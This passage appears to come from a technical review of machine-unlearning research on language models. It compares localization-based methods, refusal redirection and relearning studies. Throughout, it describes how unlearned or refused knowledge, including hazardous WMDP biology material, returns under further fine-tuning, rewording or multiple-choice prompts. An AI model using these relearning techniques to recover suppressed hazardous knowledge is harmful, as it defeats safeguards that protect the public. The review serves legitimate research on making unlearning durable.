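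The probe standard can also favor the wrong result. Guo and colleagues trained models to assign athletes to false sports, then used probes to look for the true sport after each layer. When training changed only the MLPs that look up facts, the probes' accuracy on the true sport fell to about zero by the last layers. With three sports, probes on a model never trained on these athletes should be right roughly a third of the time. Near-zero accuracy means the model now encodes a falsehood, which no retrained reference would do.

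How quickly a model relearns forgotten facts depends on the facts as well as on the unlearning method. Guo and colleagues retrained their models on half of the forgotten facts and tested them on the other half. On CounterFact, a dataset of unrelated facts, no model relearned anything, whichever components the editing had changed. But on multiple-choice questions, models edited outside the lookup MLPs still chose the original answer more often than models edited inside them. A model that has truly forgotten can also fail the relearning test. If the forget set is a list of basketball players, a model retrained on half of it can infer that the other half play basketball too.

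### What "unlearning" should mean

Two position papers from 2026 try to fix the meaning of the word, and they choose different meanings. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for attempts to match the retrained reference for a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining". They use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set may contain only a sample. If $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the model that training produces from data $D$, $S$ is the forget set and $S_{\text{full}}$ is every training example of the concept, the two targets are

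$$\text{untraining: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

Suppose three articles say that author X was born in Lisbon, and the forget set contains only one of them. Untraining on that article should leave "Lisbon" in place, while unlearning X's birthplace has to remove it. The two have the same target when the forget set contains every relevant example, as it does in TOFU.

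The distinction affects what to expect of a method. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. Untraining may also require no change to the model if it would have got the example right without training on it.

Yoon and colleagues classify LUNAR as behavioural refusal, along with training a model to reply "I don't know", and consider both a kind of alignment. Their main concern is that a model can keep abilities after unlearning the examples that taught them. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. A model that refuses those problems would pass the usual tests, even if it had kept a general skill in mathematics that a model retrained without the data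 lacks.

Some applications don't need the knowledge circuit dismantled. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues agree that controlling outputs is often enough, and object mainly to calling it machine unlearning. They also grant that a retrained model's made-up answers may be undesirable. Redirection avoids those answers, and the developer doesn't have to trace every document that taught the fact. It is easiest to justify when the developer keeps the weights private. If other people can fine-tune or compress the model, knowledge left in the weights may resurface even if the released version never reveals it.

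### Training the components that look a fact up

Guo and colleagues reasoned that if unlearning changes only the components that express a fact, the model may still retrieve the fact through others, so they trained the MLPs that look up the fact instead. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they found these MLPs by training probes to predict each athlete's sport after every layer and choosing the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they identified the components that act directly on the output logits, then looked for MLPs that influence the logits through those components.

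Gradient descent changed only the chosen MLPs, using a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first part raises the probability of a false answer, such as baseball for a basketball player. The second preserves the other facts, and the third preserves the model's handling of ordinary text. These experiments therefore replaced facts rather than teaching the model to refuse. In other copies, Guo and colleagues trained either the whole model or only the components that causal tracing ranked highest by their effect on the output.

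They edited 16 or 64 athletes at a time and averaged the results over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new sport more often than any of the other copies, by a margin of more than 40%. Retraining on half of the athletes recovered about 20% of the forgotten information in these models, compared with as much as 63% in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing. Probes on the early layers of the causal-tracing models still identified the original sport almost perfectly.

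The probe result partly follows from the method, since Guo and colleagues used probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and relearning results don't have this weakness and are good evidence that the choice of components can affect how robust the forgetting is. However, the advantage was small when the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf.

### MANSU: locate, mask and train

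MANSU starts by automatically searching for the circuit. For 50 forget-set questions, Sadhu and colleagues add up gradients along a path between the original prompt and a corrupted version. This gives each connection an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the answer. They rank the MLPs by the total score of their incoming connections and keep the top ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are in layers 14 to 17, 19 to 21 and 29 to 31.

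The next step protects weights that the retain set needs. For each weight $\theta_i$ in the chosen MLPs, Sadhu and colleagues estimate how sensitive the model's retain-set predictions are to it:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The 1% of weights with the highest values receive no updates. Training changes the rest of the chosen MLPs and freezes everything outside them, minimizing

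$$-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)_{D_r}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so the first term is gradient ascent. The second term penalizes departures from the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$, on the retain set. MANSU applies likelihood suppression to a small part of the network, so the claim that it dismantles the circuit depends on having found the right part. After training, a final step enlarges any change too small to survive compression.

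The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's biology questions, including variants that omit or replace one part of the method.

| Version | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
| No protected weights | 0.451 | 0.461 | 0.449 |
| No final enlargement | 0.513 | 0.489 | 0.471 |
| Random circuit of the same size | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.470 |
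| Lowest-ranked components | 0.551 | 0.441 | 0.451 |

MANSU made the model forget only some of the targeted knowledge. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, an accuracy of 0.763 means it knows about 68% of the answers, and 0.430 means it knows 24%. By that estimate, the model kept about a third of its knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues also aimed to keep retain-set and general performance within two percentage points of the original, but the model lost 3 points on MMLU and 24 on the retain set. On Qwen-3-8B, MANSU lowered forget-set accuracy from 0.803 to 0.617 and MMLU from 0.741 to 0.729.

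NPO did almost as well on the Llama model, with 0.443 on the forget set and 0.563 on MMLU. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieved only half of MANSU's forgetting, but their results table contradicts this. On WMDP's chemistry questions, NPO produced more forgetting than MANSU (0.253 against 0.333), but it also lowered the MMLU score more (0.538 against 0.584). These scores don't show that MANSU dismantles a circuit and NPO does not, so that claim needs support from other measurements.

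There is also some doubt about which part of recall MANSU changes. In its search, MANSU scores connections by their effect on the output, which may favour the components that express a fact over those that store it, as Guo and colleagues warned. Three of MANSU's ten MLPs are in the last three of the model's 32 layers. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that late layers store facts, although elsewhere in the paper they cite earlier work that placed facts in the middle layers.

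### Targeting an answer or a concept inside the model

Kim and colleagues choose the layer separately for each token of the forgotten answers. Their method, TULIP, converts the hidden state after each layer directly into vocabulary scores, a technique called the logit lens. It then finds the earliest layer from which the forgotten token stays in first place through to the output. This is its estimate of where formation ends and readout begins. If $h$ is the hidden state there, $\phi$ the model's final normalization and $w_t$ the vector that the model uses to score token $t$, the forgetting loss is

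$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\cos^2\big(\phi(h),\, w_t\big)\right]$$

Its gradient reaches only the layers up to that point. A second term keeps the model's states on the retain set close to those of the original model at every layer, because a layer that reads out the answer to one question may still be forming the answer to another.

Kim and colleagues judge TULIP mainly against the retrained reference. On Llama-3.1-8B, its forget quality was 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72 for 2, 10 and 20 TOFU authors, higher than LUNAR's each time. But on Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.16 for 20 authors, below LUNAR's 0.37. The loss also removes the answer only from the hidden-state direction that scores that exact token, so the state could still encode the same fact in another form.

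*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits the weights without training on the answers to be forgotten. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits vectors into many features that people can often interpret. PISCES finds features whose strongest associated tokens relate to a concept such as Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. It then looks for rows of the MLPs' down-projections that contain these features, sets the features to negative values and rebuilds the rows.

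Across eleven concepts, Gemma-2-2B kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the concept after PISCES edited it, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 7.7%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on texts about each concept that did not contain the test answers. Accuracy rose to 51.5% of the original in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama. With RMU, Llama's accuracy rose to 93.2%, so the knowledge was harder to recover after PISCES. One reason PISCES did not prevent more of the recovery may be that it edits only MLPs, while attention heads may store facts too.

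*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports direct edits. It reports that existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameter vectors that encode a concept, whereas ablating those vectors removed the model's knowledge of it.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) doubt that locating where a model stores knowledge helps it unlearn that knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B to forget 20 TOFU authors with NPO, updating only 10% of the rows in the MLPs' down-projections, chosen either by one of three localization methods or at random. They plotted retention against forgetting during training and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. Random selection gave the largest area on both models, with 0.529 on Llama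 and 0.582 on OLMo2, compared with 0.525 and 0.542 for the best localization method on each.

The localization methods might have chosen the wrong rows, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set by changing only a random 10% of rows. They then restricted unlearning to either those rows or a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and five seeds, they found no significant difference between the two choices (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the rows trained on the forget set and 0.625 for the others.

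Lee and colleagues also tried training each MLP's output to match the retrained reference directly. Changing the other rows worked about as well as changing the right ones. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require one particular set of parameters.

In half of these runs, however, unlearning never changed the rows in which the model had learned the facts, so other rows must have cancelled their effect. Good forgetting on the test questions therefore doesn't show that the weights in which the model learned the answers have changed. The experiment measured forgetting only immediately after unlearning, so it doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who found an advantage when they changed the question format or retrained the model.

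Sadhu and colleagues present their random-circuit control as a direct rebuttal to doubts about localization. Editing a random circuit of the same size reduced forget-set accuracy only to 0.500, compared with 0.430 for the circuit they had located, and MMLU was also lower with the random circuit. They also report that the located circuit changed more, but that result is almost guaranteed for a method that edits this circuit.

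The located circuit had a modest advantage over the random circuit in the control, which used only one random draw. The random circuit still produced 79% of MANSU's drop in forget-set accuracy, and the lowest-ranked components produced 64%. The difference in MMLU can't be attributed to location alone, because a version that kept the located circuit but skipped the final enlargement scored 0.513 on the forget set and 0.471 on MMLU, almost the same as the random circuit.

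Redundant storage makes the result even harder to interpret. If a model holds a fact in several places, editing a random circuit might damage one copy or interfere with the readout that all the copies share. Editing the located circuit might remove the copy that contributes most to the output but leave a weaker one intact. Accuracy would fall in each case, so the control wouldn't distinguish between them. A better comparison would use many random circuits, train each until the model had forgotten as much as it did with the located circuit, and then measure how quickly the answers returned.

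Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, came closer to testing durability. They taught OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, storing the forget set and the retain set in separate, randomly chosen weights. They then scored how well each unlearning method concentrated its changes on the forget set's weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed the answers well but scored only 0.515. A simple method that was given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, that method leaked the fewest forgotten addresses.

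This favours localization, with some reservations. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted further training as well as the method with the known location did. That method also used a different loss from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. Boglioni and colleagues had also kept the forget and retain sets in separate weights, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiment the retain set could use every weight, including those that later learned the forget set. Facts from ordinary training are unlikely to be so separate. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen weights from the start.

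## Why further training brings redirected answers back

If a model relearns a forgotten fact from training data that doesn't contain it, the fact was probably still in its weights. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthplaces of authors X and Y, and someone then trains it to answer "Lisbon" for X. If it also starts to answer "Oslo" for Y, the training data can't have supplied that answer. This inference fails when the model can work out the answer from the facts it was trained on, as with the basketball players, where it can infer one half of the list from the other. So the facts in a relearning test have to be independent of one another.

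### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this inference. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $F$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

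$$I\big(U(\theta);\,F\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the weights after unlearning would be no guide to the year. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They made Llama-3-8B forget a set of independent facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

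For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain-set loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. This rate is the accuracy after further training divided by the original model's accuracy, and it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a chance score of 25% would count as 42% recovery, but 88% is well above that.

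Results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it invented birthdays, made it forget them, and retrained it on some of them. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, which is close to the rate expected from guessing if the original model knew nearly all the dates. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so those changes are easier to undo. TOFU and PISTOL, the main benchmarks for LUNAR, also consist of facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

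Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments comes closer to redirection. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught it birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they froze the first half, so that whatever it stored about the birthdays survived, and trained only the second half to forget. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on part of them brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that later layers suppress. However, they didn't train this model to refuse, and they warn that the test may fail if each fact is hidden in a separate place, so a failure to recover facts is weaker evidence than a success.

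### What to compare the recovery with

Many relearning tests train on the forgotten answers themselves, which almost any model will eventually learn. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that enough training on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set examples restored the knowledge after every unlearning method, while training on indirect substitutes recovered far less. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that no method it tested prevented relearning of WMDP's biology material once the researchers tried enough learning rates. Neither result shows how much knowledge remained after unlearning, because a model that never had the knowledge might also have learned it from the same training.

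The obvious control is a retrained reference that receives the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) scores recovery against such a reference, but for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as vectors. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made the comparison in language models, training each one on a random tenth of its forget set. It measured the shortest prefix of an answer that led the model to produce the rest. The retrained reference stayed hard to prompt this way throughout. Models unlearned with RMU rebounded sharply, while those unlearned with NPO recovered least.

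Low recovery can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised WMDP accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little accuracy, but this did not show that they had forgotten more cleanly.

### Benign relearning

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that training on harmless data can bring back unlearned answers, an effect they called benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained it on questions that left out the title of one book by each author. After light unlearning, this test and a similar one with Harry Potter characters each recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

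They also took models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material and trained them further on general, publicly available text that answered none of the test questions. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the further training.

A smaller experiment suggests why related data might help. Retraining on one item brought back another more readily when the model had linked the two more tightly. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it forget them, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model again produced "Mark" in every test after 17 training steps. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

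*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that shared subject matter explains less of benign relearning than it had seemed to. An earlier benchmark had compared closely related, loosely related and unrelated text, but the sets differed in size, so models had trained longer on some than on others. With equal training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the characters.

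They then separated subject from wording. The forgotten facts were the full names of ten TOFU authors. One training set asked other questions about the same authors, and another asked for the full names of different authors. To measure similarity of wording, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

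Questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten material, compared with 0.23 for other questions about the same authors. The table shows the share of forgotten names that each set restored.

| Training steps | Same authors, other questions | Different authors, same kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 47 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

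Yoon and colleagues trace this to the stock phrasing of TOFU's answers, which often begin with words like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning suppressed this phrasing more strongly than the name that followed. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the model completed them with the right name about 90% of the time. Further training on questions of the same kind restored the phrasing, and the names returned too. Rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning largely prevented the names from returning, and after 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, further training brought back none.

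The evidence that similar wording brings the answers back is weaker outside TOFU. In a test on a biochemistry article, the text meant to match only the article's sentence structure also kept the name of the enzyme the article discussed, so the shared subject may have helped bring the answers back.

### How one shared shift could bring back every answer

Extending the two-dimensional example of redirection shows why training on one author might restore answers about another. The numbers are invented, and the example is not from any of the papers discussed here. Author X's activation still encodes Lisbon and author Y's still encodes Oslo, and each correct answer has a logit of 3. The edit adds the shift $r = (0, 3)$, which raises the logit of "I don't know" to 6.

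How much of the shift a question receives depends on the detector $u$ in the edited matrix. If $h$ is the matrix's input, the strength of the shift is $g = u \cdot h$. Suppose the input has one coordinate that both forget-set questions share and one specific to each author:

$$h_X = (2, 1, 0), \qquad h_Y = (2, 0, 1), \qquad u = (0.5, 0, 0)$$

Both questions then receive the full shift, since $g_X = g_Y = 1$. Now train the model to answer "Lisbon" for author X, and let training change only $u$. Each gradient step moves $u$ along $h_X$, so the shift for author Y changes in a fixed proportion to the shift for author X:

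$$\frac{\Delta g_Y}{\Delta g_X} = \frac{h_X \cdot h_Y}{h_X \cdot h_X} = \frac{4}{5}$$

If training lowers $g_X$ from 1 to 0.2, $g_Y$ falls to 0.36.

| | Strength of shift | Right answer | "I don't know" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author X, before | 1 | 3 | 6 | I don't know |
| Author X, after | 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 | Lisbon |
| Author Y, before | 1 | 3 | 6 | I don't know |
| Author Y, after | 0.36 | 3 | 2.16 | Oslo |

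The training data never mentioned Oslo. The model answers "Oslo" because it still encoded Y's birthplace, and training on X weakened the refusal that hid it. If unlearning had removed the birthplace, "Lisbon" and "Oslo" would both have a logit of 0 for author Y, and the model could only guess once the refusal weakened.

The example also fits the results on wording. A question about a retained author may trigger part of the shift if it resembles the forget-set questions, and training the model to answer it correctly would weaken the detector for forget-set questions too.

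Without the shared coordinate, the ratio would be zero and training on X would leave Y's refusal in place. Deeb and Roger warned about this case, in which a model hides each fact separately. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) tries to create it. For two groups of facts, A and B, its method first makes the model forget A while retaining B, then makes it forget both. The paper explains the intended effect in terms of "inhibitors". Relearning B switches off any inhibitor that covers B, including one shared with A, but the inhibitor that covers only A stays on. Relearning A can still bring back B, depending on the unlearning method.

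Real redirection is more complicated than the example. Further training usually changes many weights, and Shen and colleagues recovered few or no answers when they subtracted $r$ from LUNAR's activations. Weakening the shift alone may therefore not restore an answer.

### Networks whose weights can be read

In a large model, it is hard to tell whether further training rebuilds a fact or uncovers it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks in which the stored knowledge is visible. They trained each network on a logical formula such as

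$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \;\vee\; (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \;\vee\; \dots$$

Each bracket is a clause, which stands for a fact and is satisfied when all of its variables are true. The network has to detect whether an input satisfies any clause. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so anyone can see from the weights which clauses the network has learned.

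Kodama and colleagues erased clauses in three ways. With gradient ascent, they trained the network to get the clause wrong. With the task-vector method, they calculated how extra training on the clause would change the weights, then applied the opposite change. With distillation, they trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They chose settings at which the network no longer detected the erased clause but still detected the others.

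They then measured the cosine distance between the clause's original weights and its weights after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. They also trained the erased networks on the other clauses only, and counted a clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of its examples within 60 epochs. The table gives distances for the neurons that detect clauses, in formulas whose clauses share no variables.

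| Method | Cosine distance | Runs that recovered, separate variables | Runs that recovered, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent had therefore hidden the clause while barely changing the direction of the weights that encoded it. Training on one clause was more likely to restore another when the two shared variables, which fits Hu and colleagues' result with linked names.

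Random drift could explain the recovery if the erasure was so slight that any disturbance would undo it. To check, Kodama and colleagues split each weight change during further training, $d_f$, into a part parallel to the change made by erasure and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel fraction is

$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

After erasure by either gradient ascent or the task-vector method, training on unrelated clauses gave averages between 0.98 and 1.00 for the erased clauses. Random changes would average about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight variables. Further training moved the weights back along the line along which erasure had moved them, even though the data contained no examples of the erased clause.

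The distillation results need more caution. A network that starts from new random weights would probably end up far from the original even if it had learned the same clause, because it could use different neurons. The distilled networks also learned slowly. They picked up the erased clause after a median of 17 epochs when trained on it alone, but none reached 80% when the data contained all the clauses together. This slowness may partly explain why they did not recover the clause from unrelated data. Distillation builds a new network without the clause, so it is closer to a retrained reference than to an edit that dismantles an existing circuit.

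### Dominant and minor components

Relearning undoes some parts of unlearning faster than others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded MLP activations on the forget set in Llama-3.1-8B and calculated their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

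If $h_o$ is an activation in the original model, $h_u$ the activation after unlearning and $h_r$ the one after relearning, the recovery ratio along component $v_k$ is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

A ratio of 1 means that relearning fully reversed the change, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Unlearning had mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along minor components were more durable. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula from a linearized model of training:

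$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, the formula predicts a reversal of only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation's direction and the leading components from each activation before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor components. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. They also tried it with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. The relearning test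 used separate facts for training and testing, following Deeb and Roger's design.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

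MCU made little difference on its own, lowering accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP Breaking. Added to CIR, it lowered accuracy by 7.2 and 5.6 points. The best combination kept MMLU at 64.7%, down from 65.1%. The distinction between components seems useful, but MCU alone was less effective than the theory suggests.

The theory may not apply to LUNAR. LUNAR's edit adds the same vector to every forget-set activation, but that vector need not lie along a dominant component of the original activations. Xiao and colleagues also did not test any method that redirects to a refusal.

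### Relearning in models trained to refuse

Little of this evidence tests redirection to a refusal, because Deeb and Roger, Hu and colleagues, and Kodama and colleagues all used other kinds of unlearning. The most direct test is in an appendix by Yoon and colleagues, who trained TOFU models to refuse, either by fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers or with DPO. They then trained these models further on questions about other authors' names, as in their main experiment.

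The models trained to refuse stopped giving the targeted names sooner than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. But they recovered nearly all of the names within a few steps of further training, while the other models recovered fewer. A model is very unlikely to guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the names must have remained in the weights. The test was small and used facts taught by fine-tuning. It also trained the models to answer exactly the kind of question they had learned to refuse, which should make a shared refusal easiest to undo. *PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning personal details, also reports that fine-tuning brought back information after DPO.

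A theory of safety training offers another possible reason why refusals are fragile. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how further training changes the probability of a desired kind of reply. Part of the change is a "rebound" toward earlier behaviour. In a simplified case, its strength is

$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 \;+\; \pi^{-}\sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^{-})^2$$

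If the desired reply is a refusal, $\pi^+$ is the probability of refusing and $\tilde\pi_i^+$ is the probability that a refusal uses token $i$ at a given position. $\pi^-$ and $\tilde\pi_j^-$ are the same quantities for other replies. For a model that nearly always refuses, the first sum matters most. It equals 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and 0.1 if ten opening tokens are equally likely, so a model trained on a single stock phrase should rebound more strongly than one trained on varied refusals. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this for safety training but didn't study unlearning.

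LUNAR trains activations toward a refusal, so results for models trained on the words "I don't know" may not carry over to it. Shen and colleagues tried to undo LUNAR without training the weights, and Kim and colleagues tested their own method, TULIP, against rewording and quantization. In one outside test of LUNAR, further training recovered forgotten answers. To find out how much of such recovery is due to redirection, researchers would need to give a redirected model, a dismantled one and a retrained reference the same further training on some of the forgotten facts. They would then compare how quickly each model begins to answer questions about the rest of those facts.

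## Why other questions and repeated sampling bring answers back

A forgotten answer can return without further training or any other change to the weights. The model can give it when someone asks the question differently, or in one of many replies to the original question.

### How a refusal can depend on the form of a question

In the example of authors X and Y, the edited matrix adds the refusal shift with strength $g = u \cdot h$. The detector $u = (0.5, 0, 0)$ responds only to the coordinate that both forget-set questions share. Suppose that coordinate encodes the form of the question, "Where was ... born?", while the second coordinate encodes author X. Other forms then receive less of the shift, as in these invented numbers:

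| Form of question about author X | Input $h$ | Strength of shift | Lisbon | "I don't know" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question used in unlearning | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 6 | I don't know |
| Fill in the blank | (0.8, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 | Lisbon |
| Multiple choice | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | The letter for Lisbon |

All three prompts name author X, so the model recalls Lisbon each time. The detector $(0, 1, 1)$ would catch all three, because it responds to the authors and not to the form of the question. Training favors this detector if the retain set contains the same kind of question about other authors, as LUNAR's does, since a detector of form would wrongly shift those too. In a real model, however, the inputs to the matrix mix subject and form, so the two may not separate cleanly.

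Another reason LUNAR's shift may carry over to multiple choice is that each position in these models can draw only on earlier text. If the options follow the original question, the activations within the question don't change and receive the same shift. But the later positions, including the one where the model answers, may not receive it. Sadhu and colleagues' LUNAR model still answered most of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions correctly.

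### Four ways to ask for the same fact

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made models forget 200 famous people, then asked about them in four ways. The fourth required the model to spell the answer letter by letter, which forces it to use different tokens. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B, in percent.

| Method | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
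|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Concept redirection | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Refusal fine-tuning cut the probability by 58% on plain questions, the form it was trained on, but by less than 6% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO, which trained on running text, did better on fill-in-the-blank questions but still lowered the probability on multiple choice by only about 20%. Ye and colleagues suggest that these two methods suppress particular tokens, which did not include the answer letter "A".

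On the retain set, which covers people the model was supposed to remember, refusal fine-tuning nearly halved the probability of correct answers to plain questions, from 58.9% to 30.5%, but barely changed the multiple-choice figure. The form of the question therefore seems to have triggered many of the refusals, whoever the question was about. Mistral-7B fits this pattern less well. Refusal fine-tuning lowered its multiple-choice figure for the targeted people by 11%, while gradient ascent lowered it by only 3%. But refusal fine-tuning also lowered the figure by 12% on the retain set, so the model had not specifically forgotten the targeted people.

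The last row of the table is Ye and colleagues' own method, rank-one concept redirection, which makes the model treat one person as another. To make a model forget Stephen King, they ran five sentences containing the name and averaged the inputs to one MLP's down-projection at the name's last token. Call this average $k_f$. They also averaged the hidden states at that layer for King, $h_f$, and for a replacement such as Donald Trump, $h_t$. Their change to the matrix simplifies to

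$$\Delta = \frac{(h_t - h_f)\,k_f^\top P}{1 + k_f^\top P\,k_f}$$

where $P$ removes directions that ordinary text uses, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. Like LUNAR's edit, this adds a fixed vector in proportion to a linear detector. Here the detector responds to a person's name, and the vector leads to another person instead of a refusal. The calculation took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. Asked where King's family had settled when King was 11, the edited model named Queens, New York.

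On Llama-3, concept redirection lowered the probability more than any other method for every form of question. But its effect still depended on the form, since the probability was 54.0% for multiple-choice questions. The method also replaces the truth with a falsehood. Because it edits only one matrix, a question that describes King without using the name might still retrieve what the model stores about King.

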